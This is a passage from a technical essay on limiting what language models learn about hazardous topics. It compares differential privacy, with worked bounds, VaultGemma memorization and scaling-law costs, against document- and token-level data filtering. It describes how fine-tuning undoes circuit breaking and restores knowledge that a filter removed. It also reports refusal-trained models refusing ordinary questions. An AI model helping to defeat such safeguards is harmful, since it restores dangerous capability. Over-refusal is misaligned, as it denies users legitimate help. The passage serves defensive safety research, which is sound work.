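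For item B and VaultGemma, the improvement is much larger than in these examples. Each sequence has a chance of about 1 in 24,500 of being in a given batch. Over 100,000 steps, the program uses the ten sequences about 41 times in total, but the chance that any batch contains two of them is less than 1 percent, and the chance that any contains four is about 6 in 100 billion.

A simple calculation, which is not a published result, shows how much this matters. Let $R$ be the probability of a training outcome with the ten copies divided by its probability without them. If a model trained without the copies would output the code with probability $p_0$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the probability with them to $\sqrt{p_0 \, \mathbb{E}[R^2]}$, where the average is over training runs without the copies. For DP-SGD with rare sampling,

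$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] \approx \exp\left(T (kq)^2 \left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right)\right)$$

This leaves out a small correction for batches with two or three copies. It also leaves out batches with four or more, whose tiny probability we have to add to the limit. With $T = 100{,}000$, $kq = 0.00041$ and $\sigma = 0.614$, the average of $R^2$ is about 1.25. The limit for item B is then about 1 in 900,000, compared with 0.9 percent from the chain rule.

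The true limit is probably even lower. For a single copy, this method gives a limit of about one in a million, while Google's own guarantee gives 1 in 8.5 billion. Ganesh's full calculation should therefore also give a lower limit than this method for ten copies. The calculation assumes independent sampling, which VaultGemma's program used, except that it dropped a few records from oversized batches.

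This method gives a limit of about 1 in 60,000 for 50 copies and 1 in 3,600 for 70 copies, the worst case for item B if the program repeated every document. At just over 100 copies, it no longer gives any limit. Better accounting therefore gives a useful limit for item B but not for item C. It also works only for codes and other details that are very hard to guess. If an attacker has narrowed the answer to ten candidates, the same formula with ten copies gives a limit of about 35 percent.

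### What models learn when the bound is empty

An empty bound means only that the guarantee would allow the model to learn the information, not that the model has learned it. The fact-frequency experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* shows how large the gap can be between what the guarantee allows and what a model learns.

The researchers divided 30 invented facts into six sets of five and put each fact into the training data 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times, depending on the set. They trained GPT-2 on these data for 15 epochs, so the most common facts could appear about 900 times in training. They started from a pretrained GPT-2 to imitate fine-tuning and from a randomly initialized one to imitate pretraining. They counted a set of facts as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

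At $\varepsilon = 30$, the pretrained model learned only the facts that appeared 60 times per epoch, although without noise it could learn even the rarest ones. At $\varepsilon = 13$ and $\varepsilon = 6$ it learned none. The randomly initialized model learned none at any budget stricter than $\varepsilon = 1{,}311$.

The paper gives two different thresholds for the pretrained model at $\varepsilon = 1{,}311$. It first gives 30 repetitions per epoch, but later gives 7 and lists 30 as the threshold for the randomly initialized model. The later version is more likely to be right because, according to the caption to the detailed results in the appendix, pretrained models learned at lower frequencies than randomly initialized ones.

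At $\varepsilon = 13$, the chain rule gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 800 for 60 copies. That bound is too weak to rule anything out, yet the model failed to learn the facts. This suggests that private training suppresses repeated facts well beyond the point where the proof gives a useful guarantee, which may encourage someone who wants to limit hazardous knowledge. The researchers conclude that facts will rarely appear often enough in real training data for a model with a meaningful guarantee to learn them.

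However, VaultGemma did memorize some repeated text. Google found no memorization in about a million samples, but Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that those samples were mostly of the kind a model is least likely to memorize. They tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. In each passage, the same 50 tokens always followed the 50-token opening, and they excluded continuations that merely repeated themselves or the opening. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of the continuations exactly. Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, which Google trained on the same data without DP, reproduced 10.9 percent. With five attempts, the figures rose to 9.8 and 13.6 percent.

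This does not contradict the guarantee, which is weak for text that appears in many records. The number of copies it took for VaultGemma to memorize a passage is also hard to determine, because Google has not published the model's training data. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile might occur thousands of times in a larger crawl. Some continuations may also have been easy to predict without memorization.

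In one example that is harder to dismiss, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters that looks random, and produced the second half. There are about $10^{24}$ possible second halves, so this cannot have been a guess. The hash was probably in many more than 50 training sequences, because by the rough calculation used for item B, a model would be very unlikely to complete it if it had been in only 50, even allowing for the thousands of passages the researchers tried.

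### Why large batches make a difference

GPT-2 failed to learn facts that made up a large part of its training data, while VaultGemma, at a stricter $\varepsilon$, memorized strings that can only have been a tiny part of its own. This is largely because of the number of steps and the batch size, since the noise that DP-SGD adds does not grow with the batch. Google's predictions of how well a private model would learn depended mostly on the model size, the number of steps and the amount of noise divided by the batch size, which Sinha and McKenna call the noise-batch ratio. At $\varepsilon = 6$, this ratio was about 13,000 times as high in the GPT-2 experiment as in VaultGemma's training.

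A rough estimate shows what this means for a single piece of knowledge. It is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, not a published result, and it makes some generous assumptions. Suppose $k$ records teach the same thing, their gradients always have the full clipped length $C$ and point in the same direction, and no other text helps or interferes. Suppose also that every step has the same size. A batch contains $kq$ of these records on average, so over $T$ steps they push the model a distance proportional to $kqTC$. The noise in that direction is as likely to push backwards as forwards, so it mostly cancels out and grows only to about $\sigma C \sqrt{T}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

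$$\frac{kq\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} = \frac{k}{N} \cdot \frac{B}{\sigma} \cdot \sqrt{T}$$

where $N$ is the number of records in the dataset and $B$ the batch size. The first factor is the knowledge's share of the training data, and the second is the inverse of the noise-batch ratio.

If the GPT-2 dataset contained only the invented facts, it had 580 examples. Training for 15 epochs with batches of 64 would then take about 136 steps.

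| Knowledge | Share of the records | Average copies per batch | Signal to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fact with 60 copies, $\varepsilon = 30$ (learned) | 10% | 6.6 | 150 |
| GPT-2, fact with 60 copies, $\varepsilon = 13$ (not learned) | 10% | 6.6 | 110 |
| VaultGemma, item A | 1 in 12.7 billion | 0.00004 | 0.02 |
| VaultGemma, item B | 1 in 1.3 billion | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| VaultGemma, item C | 1 in 635,000 | 0.8 | 420 |

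One of the GPT-2 facts made up a tenth of the data, but its signal was too weak for the model to learn it at $\varepsilon = 13$. Item C makes up less than two millionths of VaultGemma's data, yet its signal is nearly four times as strong, because VaultGemma used batches about 8,000 times as large as GPT-2's and trained for about 700 times as many steps.

These numbers are rough. The 20,000 explanations of item C use different words and symbols, so their gradients only partly agree. If only a tenth of each gradient concerned the method itself, the ratio would drop to 42, which is below the level at which GPT-2 learned anything. A different model or step size could also change the threshold. But the ratios for items A and B are so far below those for the GPT-2 facts that VaultGemma almost certainly did not learn either item, and the ratio for item C is at least in the range where learning is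 plausible.

If VaultGemma had the same threshold as GPT-2, it would need between 5,000 and 7,000 aligned copies to learn a fact. The bound for a 12-digit code stops providing a guarantee at just over 100 copies. Between those counts, a developer has reason to expect that the model learned little but has no proof. A larger private model, trained with larger batches and more steps, could well learn facts that VaultGemma missed, so results from a small experiment may give a false sense of safety.

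### Lowering ε

The obvious way to extend the guarantee to item C is to train with a stricter privacy budget. Suppose the developer wants to give all 20,000 sequences together the protection that VaultGemma gives one sequence ($\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$). By the chain rule, each sequence would need $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and a $\delta$ of about $2 \times 10^{-15}$.

The signal-to-noise ratio better shows how meeting the target budget would affect training. When the noise is heavy, this ratio is approximately the $\mu$ of *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, and the target budget requires a $\mu$ of about 0.33. The ratio for item C is 420, so the noise multiplier would have to rise by a factor of nearly 1,300, from 0.614 to about 780. The noise vector would then be about 48 times as long as the sum of half a million gradients that all pointed in exactly the same direction,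 and the model would learn almost nothing from any of its training data. With VaultGemma's actual settings, the noise vector was 4 percent as long as that sum.

Larger batches usually make private training work better, but they don't help here because doubling the batch also doubles the number of item C's sequences in it. The developer then has to double the noise, so the ratio of noise to batch size stays the same. Training for fewer steps helps a little. Cutting 100,000 steps to 100, which is hardly any training, would reduce the noise by a factor of about 32, but the noise vector would still be longer than the largest possible sum of gradients.

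The developer's remaining option is to enlarge the dataset. Growing it by the same factor of nearly 1,300 would give the guarantee for item C with a noise-batch ratio no worse than VaultGemma's. That would take about 17 quadrillion tokens, and none of the added text could explain the method.

Even this would achieve little, because a model is much more likely to succeed at item C without the documents than to guess a random code. If a model trained without the 20,000 documents would solve a quadratic equation 10 percent of the time, $\varepsilon = 2$ for the whole group would allow a success rate of up to 74 percent. To keep the rate to about 11 percent, the group's $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.1, which would require many times more noise.

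### Treating a topic or source as one record

Another approach is to change the privacy unit so that everything on one topic counts as a single record. The guarantee for one record would then cover item C by definition. Chua and colleagues advocate a similar change to protect prolific writers, who, like well-covered topics, appear in many records.

The difficulty is that there are far fewer topics than sequences. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* points out that when the unit is a user, the data budget is the number of users instead of the number of training examples. If every topic were the size of item C, VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences would make up 635,000 topics. Charles et al. worked with a comparable number of users, in the hundreds of thousands, in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. But they were fine-tuning models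 that had already been trained on language and had hundreds of millions of parameters, not a billion.

With 635,000 records, a batch of half a million would contain most topics at every step, so random sampling would hide very little. If every batch used every topic, the noise multiplier would have to be about 960 for the same budget and number of steps. Relative to the largest possible sum of gradients, this is the same amount of noise as before, 48 times too much. The amounts match because both methods require 20,000 documents together to have almost no effect on the model.

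Topics also overlap more than people do. For example, a chemistry exercise that involves a quadratic equation belongs to both chemistry and algebra. The scheme that Ganesh and colleagues devised for emails could in principle handle this overlap if topics replaced senders and recipients. If each topic could appear in at most ten documents, the program would discard at least 19,990 of the 20,000 documents on item C before training began. DP would then have to hide at most ten documents, and most of the protection would come from discarding the rest. The selection also tends to favour documents with fewer topics, so it would probably keep a plain algebra lesson rather than the chemistry exercise.

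This version of DP also depends on accurate topic labels. Ganesh and colleagues treat two datasets as neighbouring if they differ in the contents of one user's emails but have the same record of who wrote to whom. The equivalent for topics is to hold the labels fixed, so if a classifier failed to label an explanation of item C as algebra, the explanation would fall outside the protected record. With thousands of documents to label, a classifier could easily make a few hundred such mistakes.

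Treating each website as one record avoids the labelling, but it helps only if the knowledge is concentrated on a few sites. If the 20,000 explanations were spread over 5,000 websites, they would still span 5,000 records, and the bound would still be vacuous. Per-user guarantees have the same weakness when several users share a secret, as Ponomareva and colleagues note.

A topic-sized unit would also apply to every topic, harmless or not. A model that could not learn algebra from 20,000 documents could not learn cookery or first aid from 20,000 either. It could learn only what nearly all topics have in common, such as grammar. As with item B, a developer who can identify the documents on one unwanted topic would do better to delete them.

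## Estimating the cost in compute and capability

Protecting a whole topic would ruin a model. Even if the developer protects only single sequences, training takes far more computation to reach a given level of ability, and the finished model knows less, particularly about anything rare.

### Why private models are small

The noise that DP-SGD adds at each step does not grow with the batch, so the simplest way to reduce its effect is to average it over more records. But larger batches take more computation. Training a model requires roughly

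$$\text{operations} = 6 \times M \times B \times S \times T$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters, $B$ the batch size, $S$ the number of tokens in a sequence and $T$ the number of steps. A developer with a fixed amount of compute who wants batches ten times as large has to use a smaller model, shorter sequences or fewer steps. Sinha and McKenna give this as the reason for cutting VaultGemma's sequences to 1,024 tokens. In ordinary training, many small batches teach a model about as much as a few large ones, at least up to a certain size, so the developer can spend the compute on parameters instead.

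Large models also receive more noise in total, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters while the clipping limit stays the same. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023), an image classifier with 947 million parameters, pretrained without DP and fine-tuned with DP-SGD, still reached 88.5 percent accuracy on a standard test at $\varepsilon = 8$, only 1.4 points below the same model fine-tuned without DP. This fine-tuning result goes against the expectation, which the paper attributes to many privacy researchers, that the added noise would make DP-SGD work worse as models grew. But a developer who wants to limit what a model learns in pretraining cannot start from a model pretrained without DP.

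### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, Ryan McKenna and others worked out such laws for DP by training BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They tried 18 values of the noise-batch ratio (the noise divided by the batch size), from 1/64 down to about one in 8 million, as well as no noise at all. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences. They then assumed that a larger batch with proportionally more noise would give the same loss, which let them predict the results of runs that would have taken too much compute.

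The best private models were typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary ones. With $10^{22}$ operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters with DP and about 10 billion without it. The usual rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but with DP at $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

The training settings for VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, imply about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations and 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 tokens per parameter. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters without differential privacy.

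Extra compute also stops helping at some point. This follows from the rule of thumb for DP-SGD, which Berrada and colleagues write as $\varepsilon \approx B\sqrt{T}/(\sigma N)$, where $N$ is the number of records. Rearranging it gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{B} \approx \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\varepsilon N}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the batch size. A larger batch is more likely to include any given record, so where the rule applies, the developer has to add just enough noise to cancel the benefit of the larger batch. Only more records, a larger $\varepsilon$ or fewer steps will then reduce the noise-batch ratio. The rule does not apply to batches smaller than roughly $N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$, where the noise multiplier is already about as low as it can safely go, so a larger batch does reduce the ratio.

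### Planning a training run

A developer can use these results to find the point beyond which more compute isn't worth buying. The table gives some of the researchers' predictions, all with $\delta = 10^{-8}$. The last column is the loss (lower is better).

| Records | $\varepsilon$ | Useful operations | Best model size | Batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | $8.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 19 million | 23,000 | 4.62 |
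| 10 million | 1 | $3.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 17 million | 78,000 | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 49 million | 220,000 | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 1 | $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 130 million | 220,000 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 |

Suppose a developer has 10 million records, wants $\varepsilon = 1$ and has a compute budget of $10^{21}$ operations. The loss stops improving at about $3.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so more than 95 percent of the budget would be wasted. The developer would do better to spend the money on collecting data, or to accept $\varepsilon = 4$, which would let the model benefit from ten times as much compute.

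More training records can also compensate for a smaller $\varepsilon$. The loss with 100 million records at $\varepsilon = 4$ is the same as with 10 million at $\varepsilon = 64$, so ten times the data permits an $\varepsilon$ one-sixteenth as large. This is a good trade for someone trying to limit memorization of hazardous information, provided the new records do not contain more copies of it.

The table also shows how much a larger privacy unit raises the loss. If a developer with 100 million sequences protects authors instead of sequences, and each author wrote ten sequences, $N$ falls to 10 million. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the loss then rises from 2.26 to 3.73, which is about the difference between choosing among 10 equally likely words and choosing among 42.

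VaultGemma was limited by compute rather than data. With 12.7 billion sequences, $\varepsilon = 2$ and 100,000 steps, the turning point is a batch size of about 57 million, over a hundred times what Google used. The formula is rough, but even if the true turning point is several times lower, a company willing to spend more on compute could train a better model on the same data with the same privacy guarantee.

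The predictions are based on tests of only one family of models on one dataset. When the researchers checked their assumption about batch size, they also found that smaller batches gave a lower loss at higher noise-batch ratios, which they could not fully explain. However, Google used a refined version of the method to plan VaultGemma and predicted its final loss to within 1 percent.

### How capable VaultGemma is

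Loss is an abstract measure, so Google also ran VaultGemma on standard tests. Gemma 3 1B is a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. All scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
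| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This slightly overstates their usefulness, since GPT-2 beats VaultGemma by almost nine points on HellaSwag, where random guessing would score 25.

VaultGemma does worst relative to Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, with little more than a quarter of its score. This is what one would expect if private training mainly removes individual facts. (TriviaQA is also the only one of the three tests in which the model has to produce the answer itself.)

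The comparison with Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of DP. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so part of the gap may come from Google's later improvements. But the comparison also matches the models by size and ignores compute. Ordinary training with the same number of operations could have produced a model about fifty times larger than VaultGemma, so at equal compute DP may well reduce capability by more than the table shows.

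### Factual accuracy

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Krithika Ramesh and others tested whether private models state more falsehoods. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the text. A second model split that text into small claims and checked each one against the real article. The FactScore is the percentage of claims that the article supported.

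| Subject of the articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (231 topics) | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| AI (124 topics) | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Random (250 topics) | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Neither Gemma 2 2B nor Gemma 3 1B is a perfect control for VaultGemma, because the first was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters, and the second is the same size but has a different training recipe. The two score about the same on science, so size alone probably doesn't explain VaultGemma's eleven-point deficit. A better control would be a one-billion-parameter model trained with VaultGemma's data and recipe but without differential privacy, which nobody seems to have trained.

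VaultGemma's tie with GPT-2 on science is striking because Wikipedia's editors created these articles after GPT-2 was trained. But many of the subjects, such as malaria therapy, were not new, so GPT-2's training data could have included other texts about them.

The fine-tuning experiment is cleaner because it compares versions of one model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the science and AI articles mixed with 20,000 others. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 32.9 to 37.7. With DP, the score was 33.8 at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6 at $\varepsilon = 8$, slightly below the starting score. On science topics, ordinary fine-tuning added 4.0 points, and DP fine-tuning added about 1.5 at either budget. These differences are small, and the one at $\varepsilon = 16$ on AI topics was not statistically significant.

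The automatic checker is also imperfect. Five graduate students checked a sample of the AI articles and often disagreed with it about whether a source supported a claim. But they too found that the private model's claims were supported less often. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of the private model's.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that privately fine-tuned models often predicted the text of the articles better than the ordinary model did, but made more factual errors. This complicates planning because scaling laws forecast only average predictive performance. Two training runs with the same forecast loss could produce models that differ considerably in factual knowledge.

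The researchers attribute this to DP flattening the model's output distribution, which spreads probability over more possible next tokens. They illustrate this with a tiny model that learns statements about a person, a food and a place by counting which word follows which. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 are true. Adding noise to the counts makes some pairs of words that never occurred look as if they had, so the model combines the wrong people, foods and places. The more noise they added, the more false statements the model produced.

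The fine-tuned GPT-J models showed similar flattening. It took more tokens to account for 90 percent of the probability, and the number rose as the privacy budget became stricter. Raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, has a similar effect but leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. On the new articles, DP also changed which tokens ranked highest.

This description seems right, but it may not explain much. A model that never learned a fact should spread its probability across the possible answers. But it then has to write something, and these models wrote a falsehood instead of leaving the fact out.

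### Whether accuracy requires memorization

Better algorithms may close some of this gap, but there is an argument that they cannot close all of it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model has to memorize some individual examples to be as accurate as possible, if the data has a long tail of rare cases. He counts an example as memorized if including it makes the model much more likely to get that example right:

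$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{correct with the example}] - \Pr[\text{correct without it}]$$

A hypothetical hospital trains a model on 1,000 case records to name the patient's disease. Most patients have common illnesses, but 300 unusual diseases each affect one patient in a thousand, and 10,000 very rare conditions each affect one in a million. On average, about 110 of the unusual diseases and 10 of the very rare conditions will appear in exactly one record.

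Memorizing the 10 freak cases is practically useless, since the hospital will probably never see another. But the 110 unusual diseases will account for 11 percent of future patients, and a model that doesn't learn from single records will get most of those patients wrong unless it can work out the answer some other way. Each disease appears only once in the data, so the model can't tell the unusual diseases from the freak cases and has to memorize all 120 records to get the benefit of the 110.

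Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 categories, whose frequencies fall off as word frequencies do. About 17 percent of the training examples are the only one in their category. A model that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which is about 15 percent.

Differential privacy limits memorization directly. At $\varepsilon = 2$, a model choosing between ten equally likely diseases could be right up to 74 percent of the time, but with a thousand possible diseases, at most 0.74 percent. The guarantee that protects item A also prevents the model from learning the name of a rare disease from one patient.

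Some later work supports Feldman. He and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from image datasets made models noticeably less accurate, and that some test images depended on one similar training image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization can also help a model combine rare pieces of knowledge. (That would presumably include dangerous pieces.)

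Other papers qualify the argument. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theories apply to typical datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) states that an earlier proof that memorization is necessary holds only when the model sees a single example from each cluster of similar cases. According to *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026), more data can gradually reduce the need to memorize, and under some definitions of memorization a model can avoid it after suitable compression.

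Feldman's theory is about assigning labels, whereas a language model can often infer a rare fact from related ones. But nobody can infer an arbitrary fact, such as the dose of an unusual drug. If the dose appears in only one training record, a differentially private model will not learn it, however good the algorithm is.

### Who bears the loss

Training with differential privacy (DP) may reduce a model's accuracy only slightly on average but much more on some inputs. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without DP, the network recognized 97 percent of 8s and 99 percent of 2s. With DP, at $\varepsilon = 6.23$, it recognized 98 percent of 2s but only 77 percent of 8s.

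Both parts of DP-SGD, clipping and noise, reduced accuracy on the 8s. Early in training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, so clipping removed more of it. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so their combined signal was weak compared with the noise. Clipping without noise gave 93 percent accuracy on the 8s, which suggests that most of the loss came from combining the two.

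They also trained a language model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private version came close to the ordinary one in overall accuracy, at just over 18 percent, but used a smaller vocabulary and favoured very common words. Common words account for most correct predictions, so the overall score hardly changed.

Researchers have since disputed how general the effect is. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that, on two datasets about people, DP did not always reduce accuracy more for the minority group. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) reports that group size may not be the main factor, and that how close examples are to the boundary between two answers also matters. Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on chest X-rays at $\varepsilon = 8$ and found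 no systematic increase in disparities between groups defined by age, sex and race. They attribute this to careful training that makes the private model accurate overall. However, *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) finds that tuning the settings specifically for DP does not reliably remove the disparity.

These replies give little reassurance about rare facts. X-rays of a small group of patients look much like everyone else's, so a model can apply what it learned from the majority, but there is no similar majority of examples from which it could learn an obscure drug dose. The closest recent work, *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), studies atypical examples instead of demographic groups. It proves that, for a simple two-layer network, private training produces a much larger error on such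 examples than on the data as a whole, and confirms this in experiments with images.

Unusual records do not get better protection in return for lower accuracy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate $\varepsilon$ for each training image and found that it tended to be higher, meaning weaker privacy, in the groups where the model was least accurate. Among ten kinds of picture, cats had the worst accuracy and an average $\varepsilon$ 44 percent higher than cars, which had the best. Every record stays within the overall guarantee, but an unusual one may use up more of it, so the real privacy loss of an odd and dangerous document may not be far below the limit.

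### Rare dangers and rare cures

A developer therefore cannot limit the noise to dangerous knowledge. If one web page gives the exact quantity of a chemical that makes a poison lethal, and another gives the exact dose of its antidote, the model will memorize neither.

This is a poor trade if rare useful facts greatly outnumber rare dangerous ones, which seems very likely. It is worse when the hazard is common, because a dangerous technique in 20,000 documents could survive private training, as item C might, while the treatment for an uncommon poisoning disappears. A filter can be designed to remove the page on the technique and keep the one on the treatment, though it may not always succeed.

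Feldman suggests using different privacy parameters for different subgroups where the gain in accuracy justifies the risk. A developer could do the same with data sources, training without DP on medical references that experts have vetted and with DP on web data. Vetting a few thousand books is much easier than finding every dangerous page on the web. The guarantee would cover only the web data, so it wouldn't limit memorization of any dangerous detail in the medical books. The model would still lose whatever rare and useful knowledge exists only on the web.

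### Whether wrong answers make a model safer

A private model asked for something dangerous that it did not learn may well invent an answer. This could be a benefit, since a false recipe probably will not work. Errors also compound over multiple steps. If a model gets each step of a five-step procedure right independently, at the rate VaultGemma's claims about science were correct, the whole procedure is right about 1 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent at Gemma 2's rate.

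I don't think developers should put much weight on this calculation, because the steps of a real procedure are not equally hard. Most of them are probably common knowledge, which private training preserves, and a user with some expertise could correct the model's errors on the rest. A user who can test answers can also keep asking until one works. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would include at least one correct procedure about 63 percent of the time.

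False answers are also dangerous. A wrong instruction about mixing chemicals may injure the person who follows it and their neighbours. People have good reasons to ask about hazardous substances. If a child has swallowed one, for example, a confident mistake could kill the child. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models tended to repeat the same false statements, so a parent who asked twice might take the agreement as confirmation.

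It would be safer for the model to answer "I don't know." That answer helps a would-be poisoner no more than a false recipe does, and it sends the parent to a doctor. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training could make private models answer this way, and they doubt it would eliminate the problem, since ordinary models still make things up too.

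## Filtering hazardous text and covering what the filter misses

Filtering avoids most of the drawbacks of private training. The developer looks for hazardous text in the training data, deletes any that turns up, and trains on everything else without adding noise.

A filter can also delete thousands of documents on one topic, a case where differential privacy (DP) no longer offers effective protection. But the filter only removes text that it detects. The developer has to worry about the documents it misses and about whether the model can learn the same information from harmless text.

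### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on biology. They wanted models without proxy knowledge, meaning facts related to biological weapons but harmless enough to publish. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote for this purpose.

Their filter starts with a list of keywords, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the proxy subjects. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. This step clears over 90 percent of documents and takes little computation, because the program only looks up strings. A classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain proxy knowledge, so that a hospital leaflet that mentions pathogens can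 stay. Running the classifier took 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train a model, far less than DP requires.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific and instructional text. For the first 500 billion, they deleted every document the keyword list flagged, 8.42 percent of the total, without running the classifier, because they preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. For one version of the model, they used the classifier in the final phase, where the keyword list flagged 9.36 percent of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those. If the classifier was right, using the keyword list alone deletes almost as much harmless text as hazardous text.

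The filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each possible answer on its own. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as a model trained on all the data. Adding false information about the proxy subjects to the training data did not help, and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it taught them the vocabulary.

They then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same fine-tuning. This makes sense because circuit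 breaking only obstructs access to knowledge that is still in the parameters, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good data to be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Documents about actual weapons would be harder to collect, and someone who already had them might not need the model much.

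Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt. DP has the same limitation, because it only covers what the model learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, but this is less reassuring when the person needs the model to explain a difficult procedure.

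### Filtering single tokens

Deleting a whole document is wasteful if only one sentence is hazardous. It is also unreliable, since hazardous sentences can appear in documents about something else. A model can learn from such scattered text, just as GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. No large dataset had medical tokens marked, so they labelled several million tokens using features inside an existing language model that become active on medical text. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can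 refer to a disease or to a computer program.

They then tried two ways of filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but receives no gradient for predicting them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as each filtered model. For the largest model, an unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's compute with document filtering and one seven-thousandth with token removal. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but not of other subjects.

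Token removal also made it easier to train the models to refuse medical questions. They refused these about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, and still answered ordinary questions. After refusal training, however, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They suggest compensating with a lower threshold, so that the filter deletes more harmless text but misses less medical text. A large model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. However, they worry that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses, and they recommend testing this on models with more than 7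 billion parameters.

### Model size and the cost of undoing a filter

Protein language models treat amino acid sequences as text. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. The widest filter removed 4.8 percent of the dataset's entries.

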